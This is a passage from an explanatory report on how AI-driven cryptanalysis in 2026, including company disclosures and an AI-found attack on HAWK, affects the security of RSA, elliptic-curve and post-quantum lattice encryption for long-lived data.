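The calculation also assumes that the annual risk stays constant, but AI makes that hard to believe. A year of attack in 2026 may contain far more work than a year in 2006. Aaronson (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results in a single day in October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of approximation. The costs are also low. Anthropic spent $100,000 on its model's search for cryptographic weaknesses, according to Willison (2026), and OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison adds that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had spent that much on without success, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. Mathematical problems in general may also be easier or harder for AI than well-studied ciphers.

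More attack effort probably raises the yearly risk of a break in the near term but could lower it later, because a cipher has only so many weaknesses and AI may find the accessible ones early. Suppose the yearly risk is 10% for five years and 1% for the next 20. The chance of surviving all 25 years is 48%, almost the same as with a steady 3% risk. But a cipher that survives the first five years then has an 82% chance of lasting the other 20, compared with 54% at the steady rate. An owner who can wait five years to send a sensitive file therefore gains a lot by waiting if the risk falls this way, but nothing if it stays steady.

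A cipher that has survived attack deserves more trust if the attempts to break it were likely to find a flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a cipher has a flaw within reach of AI, and that a year of intensive work would find such a flaw 60% of the time. If the year passes without a break, the chance that the flaw exists drops to 29%. A token effort with a 5% chance of success would only lower it to 49%. Surviving ten years in which few people attacked the cipher is weaker evidence of security than surviving one year of well-funded attack by strong models.

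That reasoning works only if the searchers would report a success. Academic cryptographers build careers on breaking ciphers and publish when they do, so their silence about AES is evidence that they haven't broken it. Silence from an intelligence agency is not evidence of this, and since December 2026 the same has been partly true of AI companies, which have shown that they will withhold the names of weakened algorithms. A company could help owners by publishing which ciphers its models tried and failed to break, at what key sizes, with how much computation, and how far they got.

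## Data already protected by RSA and elliptic curves

Most encrypted web traffic that an eavesdropper could have recorded since the 1990s depends on one of two public-key methods, RSA or elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer would break both. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses that may already make at least one of them less secure, though neither company has said which.

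### What the two methods rely on

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes. A toy key can use 3 and 11, which multiply to 33, with a public exponent of 3. To encrypt the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3 and takes the remainder on division by 33, which is 31. The key's owner knows both primes and can compute (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The private exponent is 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20. Raising 31 to the power 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can factor 33 can find the private exponent in the same way. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains that a practical factoring method would also yield the private key in real RSA systems, even if the software had no flaws.

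An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. The private key is a number, k, and the public key is the sum of k copies of a fixed starting point. Software can compute that sum quickly by repeated doubling, but nobody has published a comparably quick way to recover k from the result. Recovering k is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the toy key exchange with 29 and 2 relies on a version of it that uses powers instead of points.

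Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of the same strength, and the cryptographer Matthew Green warned in *A riddle wrapped in a curve* that such small keys leave no room for error. Even modest progress, if sustained, on the mathematical problem behind these keys would put all elliptic-curve cryptography at risk, starting with the smallest standard curves.

### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to solve both problems quickly, by finding how often a sequence repeats. For example, when divided by 33, the powers of 5 leave remainders of 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then the sequence repeats, so its period is 10. Because 5^10 leaves a remainder of 1, 5^10 − 1 is a multiple of 33. It also equals (5^5 − 1) × (5^5 + 1). Those two numbers leave remainders of 22 and 24 when divided by 33. 22 shares the factor 11 with 33, and 24 shares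 the factor 3. Some starting numbers, such as 2, fail, and the program then tries another.

For a real key, the period can be hundreds of digits long, and an ordinary computer has no fast way to find it. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. It can compute the remainders for a vast range of exponents in one pass, but reading the result gives only one remainder, picked at random, which doesn't reveal the period by itself. Shor's algorithm therefore adds a step, the quantum Fourier transform, that cancels out most values that don't fit the period. An ordinary computer can then work out the period from what remains.

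Discrete logarithms have a hidden repeating pattern too. In the toy exchange, the browser's private number was 5 and it sent 3, the remainder of 2^5 on division by 29. The remainder of 2^a × 3^b on division by 29 stays the same whenever a rises by 5 and b falls by 1. For example, 2^1 × 3^1 is 6, and 2^6 × 3^0 is 64, which also leaves 6. Finding that step reveals the private number. The same approach works with points on a curve.

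Longer keys offer little protection against a quantum computer. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes an RSA key roughly a billion times harder to factor with the best published method for ordinary computers, but Shor's algorithm needs only about eight times as many operations. As Koblitz and Menezes (2015) note, researchers have long known that a quantum computer could solve both factoring and the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only as a fixed power of the key length.

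### How large the quantum computer must be

Physical qubits make so many errors that a long calculation needs hundreds of them to store each reliable qubit, so estimates count physical qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå published the standard estimate for RSA with a 2,048-bit key (RSA-2048) in 2019, and Gidney revised it in 2025. In March 2026, Google Quantum AI and the start-up Oratomic published estimates for 256-bit elliptic curves.

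| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Google Quantum AI, 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Oratomic, 2026 | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | Days |

Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* announced Gidney's 2025 result. The summary on daily.dev attributes the 20-fold drop in qubits to two advances. Gidney cut the overhead of approximate arithmetic from about 1,000 times as many operations to twice as many, and better error correction let the design store idle qubits twice as densely. Part of the drop comes from running for longer. Twenty million qubits for 8 hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million.

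Forward secrecy makes an attacker break each recorded connection separately, so the time needed per key limits how quickly they can decrypt a large archive. One machine would take five weeks to break 10,000 connections at five minutes per key, and 137 years at five days per key. A small, slow machine would therefore threaten a few chosen targets long before it threatened everyone in the archive.

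The quantum computers of 2025 had between 100 and 1,000 qubits, so Gidney's design needs roughly a thousand times as many as the largest had. Oratomic's number is much closer to what those machines had, but its qubits would have to work together under error correction for days. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* describes today's machines as still too small and error-prone, but reports that the 2026 results could make the threat arrive sooner.

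It is now harder to doubt that the algorithm itself would work at this scale. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs for complete attack programs, with limits on their running time and memory. For RSA-2048 keys that meet a stated condition on the primes, the program finds a factor with probability at least 99%. Another program does the same for private keys on P-256, a widely used curve that NIST standardised. The proofs do not address the engineering question of whether anyone can build a machine to run these programs.

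### What AI has done to shorter RSA keys

Attacks on RSA with ordinary computers have also improved. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, had Claude adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics chips. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the adapted software factored an 896-bit challenge number in ten days using about 30 GPU-years of computing, the equivalent of some 1,100 chips running at once. That is the largest RSA number anyone has publicly factored.

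The usual formula for the best published factoring method gives a rough estimate of the work needed to factor larger numbers. A 1,024-bit number should take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one, or 900 GPU-years, which a large company could afford. A 2,048-bit number should take 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one, or about a trillion GPU-years. Only a new method could make factoring it practical.

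Training a model to guess the factors of a number has not produced a practical way to break RSA. *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested a model with 12 billion parameters on 15,523 numbers of 68 bits each, which an ordinary laptop can factor almost instantly. With help from a conventional algorithm, the model factored only one of them. It had learned roughly how large the factors should be, but its guesses at their later digits were close to chance.

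Google DeepMind had more success in November 2026, when its AI agents worked with cryptographers on 1,024-bit RSA. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they made signatures easier to forge and keys easier to factor, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the work reduced computation by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes four billion queries. That reduction lowers the security level by less than two bits. At a thousand queries a second, one forgery would take 46 days.

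For old data, only the factoring result matters, because forging a signature does not decrypt a recording. Websites commonly used 1,024-bit RSA keys until about 2013, often in the older TLS mode without forward secrecy. A health record sent that way in 2010 may need to stay secret until 2060. Its owner should assume that a well-funded attacker with a recording can read it now, which was already a sensible assumption before AI made the attack slightly easier.

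### The announcements of December 2026

In late November, people on social media claimed that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's information security agency was reviewing the claim. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) calls the claims about RSA false. The papers that Anthropic later published, on 30 November, concerned lattices and are a separate matter.

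On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a statement with two other agencies the same day, the NSA said it had consulted the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to migrate in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

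Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the threat was separate from the lattice papers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so its confirmation counts as a second expert opinion but not as an independent finding.

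NIST also issued a statement on 3 December. As Soghoian describes it, NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards and asked cryptographers to reconsider how long those standards will remain adequate. It did not say whether the private disclosures had prompted this.

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They said that NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. Companies rarely rush such an expensive project, so the earlier deadline is better evidence that they take the findings seriously than the wording of their statement.

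### What outsiders infer

None of these bodies named an algorithm, so outside experts studied the NSA's technical guidance. In it, the NSA told organisations to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, including all elliptic curves except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. It allowed P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a fallback. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA and P-384 might be adequate for a while. Bellovin, writing on SMBlog, also infers that some curves are no longer strong enough. Because the NSA still accepts RSA, Bellovin suspects that AI has made no progress on factoring.

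The list may partly restate an old policy, since the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms in 2015. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, says people are reading too much into the advisories. But the NSA issued the list alongside news of a real discovery, and Schneier also thought the list implied a break in elliptic-curve systems. He later added that a reliable source had described P-256 as broken. Cryptographers call a cipher broken if any attack beats its claimed security level, even if the attack is impractical.

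Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, received a briefing and gave broader advice. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes him telling organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. This conflicts with Bellovin's inference about RSA only if Prince was describing the findings. He may simply have been advising caution, since quantum computers threaten both methods anyway.

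Press reports are consistent with Bellovin. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026) relays a Financial Times story that the findings do not break RSA-2048. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies confirmed weaknesses two days later, but a weakness does not necessarily lead to a usable attack.

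The evidence against 256-bit curves is strong enough to base plans on, but the evidence that RSA-2048 is unaffected is second-hand. The public does not know which key sizes are affected, how much an attack would cost, whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same thing, or whether anyone found the weaknesses earlier. Soghoian asks whether the NSA did, and notes that only people with access to classified information can answer. An intelligence agency that had known about the weaknesses for years would already be reading the traffic it had stored.

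### Which recordings are exposed

Recorded web traffic could be exposed even while RSA-2048 is intact. Many websites have an RSA certificate, but in TLS 1.3 the RSA key only signs the exchange. The secrecy of the recording depends on the key exchange, which usually relies on P-256 or Curve25519, another 256-bit curve, in connections without post-quantum protection. If the experts are right, a break would affect mostly recent recordings, including those made after websites adopted forward secrecy.

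Stored files and emails are often encrypted with a combination of AES and RSA. Eisele explains that the sender can encrypt a file with AES, encrypt the AES key with the recipient's RSA key, and send both together. Anyone who copies both and later factors the RSA key can open the file.

| What the attacker copied | A practical attack on 256-bit curves exposes it | Factoring the RSA key exposes it | A large quantum computer exposes it |
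|---|---|---|---|
| Web connection with a 256-bit curve key exchange | Yes | No | Yes |
| Older web connection with the secret sent under the server's RSA key | No | Yes | Yes |
| File or email with its AES key locked by RSA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Connection that combined a curve with post-quantum key exchange | No | No | No known attack |
| AES file whose random key changed hands in person | No | No | No known attack |

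Upgrading the server, replacing its certificate, using a longer key or deleting the original does not protect a copy that someone has already made, because the copy contains everything the attacker needs. AES does not help either, because the attacker recovers its key from the recorded key exchange instead of searching for it.

The owner can still make some of the recorded data worthless. If the researcher's recorded upload included a password, the hospital can change it, so an attacker who decrypts the connection in 2030 will get a password that no longer works. Banks can replace card numbers, and administrators can replace the access keys that programs send to each other. They should do this after moving to a post-quantum connection, or an attacker may record the replacements too.

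Nobody can replace a diagnosis, a genome or the name of a confidential source. For these, the hospital can only work out which files it sent, when, and with which key exchange, to learn whom exposure would harm. Records that no longer need to be secret by the time an attacker can read them need no action. If a practical attack becomes available in 2028, a financial audit from 2018 that needed seven years of secrecy is safe, but a genome from the same year is exposed for most of the patient's life.

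### The dispute over secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to their findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The argument for withholding the methods is that publishing them would let anyone with enough computing power attack systems that will take years to upgrade.

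*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed people who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. One says Anthropic paused in October, and both say Google's work largely stopped in November. The NSA is also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

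The NSA has since disputed the claim that it asked for a pause, as Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said on a podcast that the government is right to decide how this research proceeds and "who sees what when". He supports government control, but his remark does not confirm that anyone has stopped work.

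Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries is an argument against pausing, but a company could accept that argument and still keep its methods secret. Opponents of the reported rules make a similar point. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) includes the phrase "No way to maintain a monopoly over math", which Mowshowitz (2026) attributes to Soghoian in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*.

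How much a pause achieves depends largely on how far behind the other developers are. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Nic Carter, who expects Chinese models that anyone can download to make the same discoveries six to nine months later. Mowshowitz himself guesses closer to 12 months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) supports the shorter figure, though finding software flaws and finding new mathematics are different skills. By the Reuters account, Anthropic has already used two of those months.

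Mowshowitz says that if the leading companies pause their search for codebreaking methods, nobody can warn defenders about what will break next, while general progress in AI keeps making the discoveries easier for anyone still looking. Supporters of a pause worry about theft. Mowshowitz quotes an Axios report that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' codebreaking work, and a pause would leave fewer methods to steal. But a thief who took the model itself could use it to do the research.

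A smaller case suggests that a withheld result may not stay secret for long. When Google Quantum AI published its estimate for elliptic curves in March 2026, it withheld the quantum circuits, which are the instructions for the attack. Okoth (2026), in *Google Builds a Quantum Attack on Crypto Encryption, But Won’t Publish It*, reports that the team instead gave a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that a result is genuine without learning how it works. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization* reports that outsiders had found the hidden improvement by early June, about nine weeks later. It adds that amateurs were using AI to look for further savings, with a program that automatically checked whether each attempt worked. EtherWorld, a cryptocurrency news site, is not a strong source. If its account is right, announcing that a better method existed and letting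 others test their attempts had much of the same effect as publishing it.

Delaying a public attack helps future traffic more than old recordings. Each month of delay gives more organisations time to switch away from RSA and elliptic curves, and everything they send afterwards is better protected. For a genome recorded in 2022 that must stay secret for 80 years, a one-year delay shortens decades of exposure by only one year.

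Keeping the names of the algorithms secret is harder to justify than keeping the methods secret. Soghoian argues that the lack of solid information is causing panic, and that a rushed migration can take important systems down. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Naming an algorithm would tell rivals where to look, but anyone who has read the NSA's list already has reason to look at 256-bit curves. Without confirmation, a hospital with ten years of uploads has to guess which ones to worry about, while a rival codebreaker can start with the most likely candidate.

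## Choosing post-quantum encryption for new data

A hospital cannot recall files it has already sent under RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, but it can choose how to protect new ones. Most organisations will choose from the algorithms that NIST picked in a public competition. According to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the selection began in 2016, and NIST released three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two machines agree on a key, and the other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are signature schemes.

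Many organisations already use ML-KEM without having decided to. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, support it, as do Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret do not affect it, but separate results that Anthropic published in November 2026 are relevant to how long it will last.

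### Noisy equations

ML-KEM relies on a problem called learning with errors, which starts from school algebra. Suppose someone picks two secret numbers, x and y, and publishes two equations, keeping only the last two digits of every result:

31x + 54y = 1

72x + 15y = 46

Anyone can solve these equations. Multiplying the first by 15 and the second by 54 makes the y term 10y in both, and subtracting one from the other leaves 23x = 69. So x is 3 and y is 2.

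Now suppose the owner adds 1 to the first answer and subtracts 1 from the second, publishing them as 2 and 45. The same steps give 23x = 0, which makes x look like 0. Multiplying by 15 and 54 also multiplies the two small errors, and together they shift the result by 69 on a scale of 100.

An attacker can still break the toy example by guessing the errors. If each answer is off by −1, 0 or 1, there are only nine combinations to try. With 1,024 equations, the number of combinations has 489 digits. Cleverer attacks exist, but no published one is feasible at the sizes in use. The largest version of ML-KEM has 1,024 unknowns and keeps remainders on division by 3,329 instead of 100. *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) defines the general problem as finding the secret numbers, given many rows of coefficients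 and a slightly wrong answer to each.

When there are more equations than unknowns, the exact answers that different secrets would produce form a lattice, and the published answers are a point close to it. Finding the secret means finding the nearest lattice point, which is the closest vector problem again.

### From equations to a shared key

In a web connection, the browser would keep the numbers 3 and 2 secret. It would send the server the coefficients and the noisy answers, 2 and 45, as its public key. The server would then send back one secret bit, such as a 1.

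The server picks two small secret multipliers of its own, 2 and 1, and adds twice the first equation to the second. That gives a new equation with coefficients 34 and 23 and the answer 49. The server then adds small errors, changing these numbers to 35, 22 and 48. To encode a 1, it adds 50 to the answer, making 98. For a 0, it would add nothing. It sends 35, 22 and 98.

The browser puts its secret numbers into the new equation, which gives 35 × 3 + 22 × 2 = 149, and keeps the last two digits, 49. It subtracts that from 98 and gets 49. Without errors, the result would be exactly 50 for a 1 and 0 for a 0. Since 49 is much closer to 50, the bit is 1. An eavesdropper has seen every number that crossed the network but doesn't know what to subtract from 98.

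ML-KEM sends 256 bits in this way, and both machines derive their shared key from those bits. The browser repeats the server's calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. Without that check, an attacker could send malformed messages and learn about the private key from how the browser reacted.

### Structured and unstructured lattices

The two rows of coefficients in the toy example, (31, 54) and (72, 15), are unrelated. A structured version would keep only the first row and make the second from it by shifting each number one place to the right and changing the sign of the one that wraps around, which gives (−54, 31). ML-KEM builds its coefficients from 256-by-256 blocks of this kind. One row of 256 numbers determines all 65,536 in the block, and the repetition allows much faster multiplication.

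It also makes the keys smaller. The public key of ML-KEM-1024, the largest version, holds 1,024 noisy answers. The largest version of FrodoKEM, which uses unrelated rows, needs 10,752.

The repetition may help attackers too. A structured set of equations is a special case of an unstructured one, so a fast way to solve FrodoKEM's equations would normally solve ML-KEM's as well. But someone might find a method that depends on the repetition and therefore works on ML-KEM but not FrodoKEM. Ryan explains that the most practical attacks ignore the structure, which is why designers felt able to use it.

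FrodoKEM's designers chose its parameter sizes cautiously and avoided structured lattices. *FrodoKEM* (Longa, 2026) describes the security of the scheme's core as "tightly related" to the learning with errors problem, which means that breaking the core should be nearly as hard as solving that problem.

### Four ways to agree on a key

HQC and Classic McEliece use error-correcting codes, which engineers invented to repair messages damaged in transmission. The sender deliberately adds errors to a message, and only the holder of the private key can remove them. Classic McEliece is based on Robert McEliece's 1978 system. HQC is much newer and keeps its keys small by using codes with a repeating pattern, so it carries the same general kind of risk as ML-KEM, though the mathematics is different.

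The table compares the largest version of each method, which its designers intended to be about as hard to break as AES with a 256-bit key. The ciphertext is what the server sends back.

| Method | What an attacker must solve | Public key | Ciphertext | Date of design | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Structured noisy equations | 1.6 kB | 1.6 kB | 2017 | NIST standard since 2024 |
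| FrodoKEM | Unstructured noisy equations | 21.5 kB | 21.7 kB | 2016 | ISO standard since June 2026 |
| HQC | Decoding of codes with a repeating pattern | 7.2 kB | 14.4 kB | 2017 | NIST's choice as backup, not yet a final standard |
| Classic McEliece | Decoding of codes without that pattern | 1,358 kB | 0.2 kB | 1978 | ISO standard since June 2026 |

In June 2026, the international standards body ISO amended its encryption standard to include FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece. NIST had considered both but chose neither. In March 2025 it picked HQC as a second method in case ML-KEM fails. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) notes that the HQC standard is still unfinished. American agencies are still telling everyone to migrate quickly to standards whose main algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, both use structured lattices.

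FrodoKEM's size is not a major obstacle for the hospital. At 10,000 uploads a day, it would add about 430 megabytes of traffic, compared with 31 for ML-KEM. The difference would matter much more to a company that handles billions of connections a day.

Classic McEliece is harder to fit into a web connection because TLS limits a key share to 65,535 bytes, and a Classic McEliece key is about 20 times larger. It suits encrypted files and email better because the sender downloads the recipient's key once, and each file then carries only about 200 extra bytes. But reusing one key for years gives up forward secrecy.

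ML-DSA signatures are compact enough for most uses. SLH-DSA avoids lattices by relying only on hash functions, but its signatures take up 8 to 50 kilobytes. That size is acceptable for signing the firmware of a machine that will run for 20 years.

### What an AI system did to HAWK

HAWK is another signature scheme that uses structured lattices. NIST asked for more signature designs in 2022, and in May 2026 it advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to a third round of expert review, according to Quantum XChange's *NIST Changed the PQC Landscape Again. What Happens When Your Algorithm Changes?* (2026).

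By June, Anthropic had an attack, which one researcher and Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One gave up on the central idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

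The attack reduces the work of recovering a private key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers offered that version as a challenge, not for actual use. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they have lost about half their bits of security. Doubling HAWK's key sizes could restore its security, but its main attraction was its small size. The attack does not work against other candidates or lattice cryptography in general.

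The result was easy to check because the attack is fast enough to run. The model wrote a test that recovered a private key from its public key, and Anthropic published code that anyone can run. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and announced it on NIST's public mailing list when it released the paper in July. Attacks that are too slow to run are much harder to check. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the model's result on a weakened version of AES was right.

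The attack weakens a common argument for newer algorithms, that experts have studied them for years without finding a flaw. It used mostly well-known mathematics, which the model applied more thoroughly than reviewers had in two years. Many more people have studied ML-KEM, and for several years longer, but most of that work was also done before AI systems could do this kind of analysis.

### The four lattice papers

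On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the work of unreleased Claude models. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that one paper describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, while the other three strengthen confidence in unstructured lattices, a slower alternative. Anthropic had shared drafts with the US government and independent cryptographers two weeks before publication.

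Some of those cryptographers belong to a newly formed panel of 21 experts from universities and industry. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), released the same day as the papers, describes the attack as a quantum algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time.

Quasi-polynomial growth is faster than polynomial growth but slower than exponential growth. A simple example is n raised to the power log n, where log n is the number of times n can be halved before it reaches 1. The table compares this example with 2^n.

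| n | Polynomial, n^3 | Quasi-polynomial, n^(log n) | Exponential, 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 512 | 2^27 | 2^81 | 2^512 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |

For structured lattices, n is the size of each repeating block. With Anthropic's algorithm, the resources needed for a quantum attack grow far more slowly with block size than cryptographers had believed. They had expected growth about as steep as in the last column.

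At the sizes in use, though, the attack is impractical. The simple formula for its running time leaves out a factor in the exponent that depends on the number of blocks. If that factor were 20, the work at n = 256 would be 2^1,280 instead of 2^64. The Review Group used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many quantum operations it would need. Even for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and with assumptions that favour the attacker, the estimate was far more than 2^1,000. ML-KEM's smallest version is meant to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, so previously known attacks need far fewer operations than this one, and even those are impractical.

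ML-KEM also avoids the kind of growth that the attack exploits. Every version uses blocks with n = 256, and higher security levels use more blocks, from two in the smallest version to three and then four. The computation needed for Anthropic's attack rises very steeply with the number of blocks.

The Review Group expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will matter in practice. Ordinary optimisation would not make the attack practical, because even a billionfold speedup would take only 30 off an exponent above 1,000. A practical attack would need another idea, probably one that weakens the effect of adding blocks.

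The same work strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic said it had found no better attack on them for quantum or ordinary computers, and its other results supported the theory behind them. The Review Group counts this as "meaningful evidence" that mainstream systems of this kind can resist quantum computers. The failure to find an attack is informative because the same search found one on structured lattices, and Anthropic published it. But only one company did this search, and other models will soon surpass the ones it used.

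### How much to trust structured lattices now

NIST (2026) assessed the papers and said on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its standards. This is unsurprising, since NIST chose them. Anthropic's view is stronger evidence, because a company that has found an attack has no obvious reason to play it down. Otto reports that Anthropic still calls ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of "the strongest public key algorithms available". On this reading, serious attempts to break the standards with strong models found nothing that threatens a key in use.

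But Anthropic also said that the work had lowered its "long-term confidence" in both standards, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, goes further and now expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured lattices and accept the larger keys. When NIST chose structured lattices in 2022, he asked why designers would "dance on the ledge" to save some space, and never got an answer that fully made sense.

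Aaronson wrote this before the paper was public. In a later update, which Tsai also quotes, he said the most important new information was that the work the attack requires rises steeply with the number of blocks. The attack's importance for real encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that rise.

Lattice encryption has also survived false alarms. Yilei Chen's 2024 algorithm for lattice problems failed because of an error in its proof. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) covers a similar claim. In August 2026, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry showed that no repair to the analysis could make that algorithm work. The Review Group reported no such flaw in Anthropic's paper after two weeks with the draft.

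The two readings are compatible because the risk depends on how long the data must stay secret. The attack needs too many resources to threaten a payment card number that matters for five years, but a genome that must stay secret until 2106 is exposed to 80 years of improvements. Until November 2026, nobody knew how a quantum computer might exploit the structure. A method is now known, though only for block sizes that nobody uses, and that makes a practical attack before 2106 more likely than it previously seemed.

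The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July 2026 that AI codebreaking could hardly have arrived at a better time, because the world is already replacing its public-key algorithms. Public-key methods are the natural target because they need an unusual kind of mathematical problem, and people have found only a handful of these and studied them too little. Designers can still drop a weak candidate, as will probably happen with HAWK, and the candidates that survive will deserve more trust. Green says the timing would not help if AI undermined all the known problems at once.

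His argument is convincing for algorithms that NIST is still considering, but weaker for ML-KEM, which browsers and messaging apps already use on a huge scale. If an AI system breaks ML-KEM in 2028, everyone can switch to another algorithm, but traffic recorded in earlier years will be readable.

The Review Group still advises organisations to continue migrating, because a quantum computer needs far fewer resources to break their current systems than to break the post-quantum replacements.

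### Paying for a higher level

The Review Group recommends the highest security level that each application can support. Moving from the middle version of ML-KEM, ML-KEM-768, to ML-KEM-1024 adds only 864 bytes to a connection, less than a small icon on a web page. ML-KEM-1024 also protects against the current form of the new attack because it has four blocks instead of three.

A higher security level may give no protection against a new kind of attack like the one that broke SIKE. Protecting against that requires a different method.

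### Combining two methods

Hybrid encryption runs two key exchanges in the same connection and derives the symmetric key from both shared secrets. An attacker who recovers only one of them cannot compute the key. The usual hybrid on the web combines ML-KEM-768 with Curve25519.

That combination protects against a flaw in ML-KEM, or a mistake in the relatively new software that implements it, as long as the curve remains unbroken. The curve adds little protection for long-lived secrets, since a large quantum computer would break it and it may already be weak. It uses only 32 bytes in each direction, so there is no reason to remove it, but the owner of a genome should treat the connection as protected by ML-KEM alone.

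A hybrid of two post-quantum methods offers more protection than either alone, because the file stays secret as long as one of them remains unbroken. A method with a 3% yearly risk of being broken has about a 47% chance of lasting 25 years. If ML-KEM and Classic McEliece each have that chance, and their risks are independent, the probability that both are broken within 25 years is 0.53 × 0.53, or 28%. That leaves a 72% chance that at least one lasts.

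The assumption of independence is optimistic, because faster AI progress in mathematics would raise the risk to both methods at once. Suppose such progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and each method's overall chance of lasting stays at 47%.

| Chance that each method lasts if progress is slow | If progress is fast | Chance that at least one lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 47% | 72% |
| 74% | 20% | 65% |
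| 90% | 4% | 53% |

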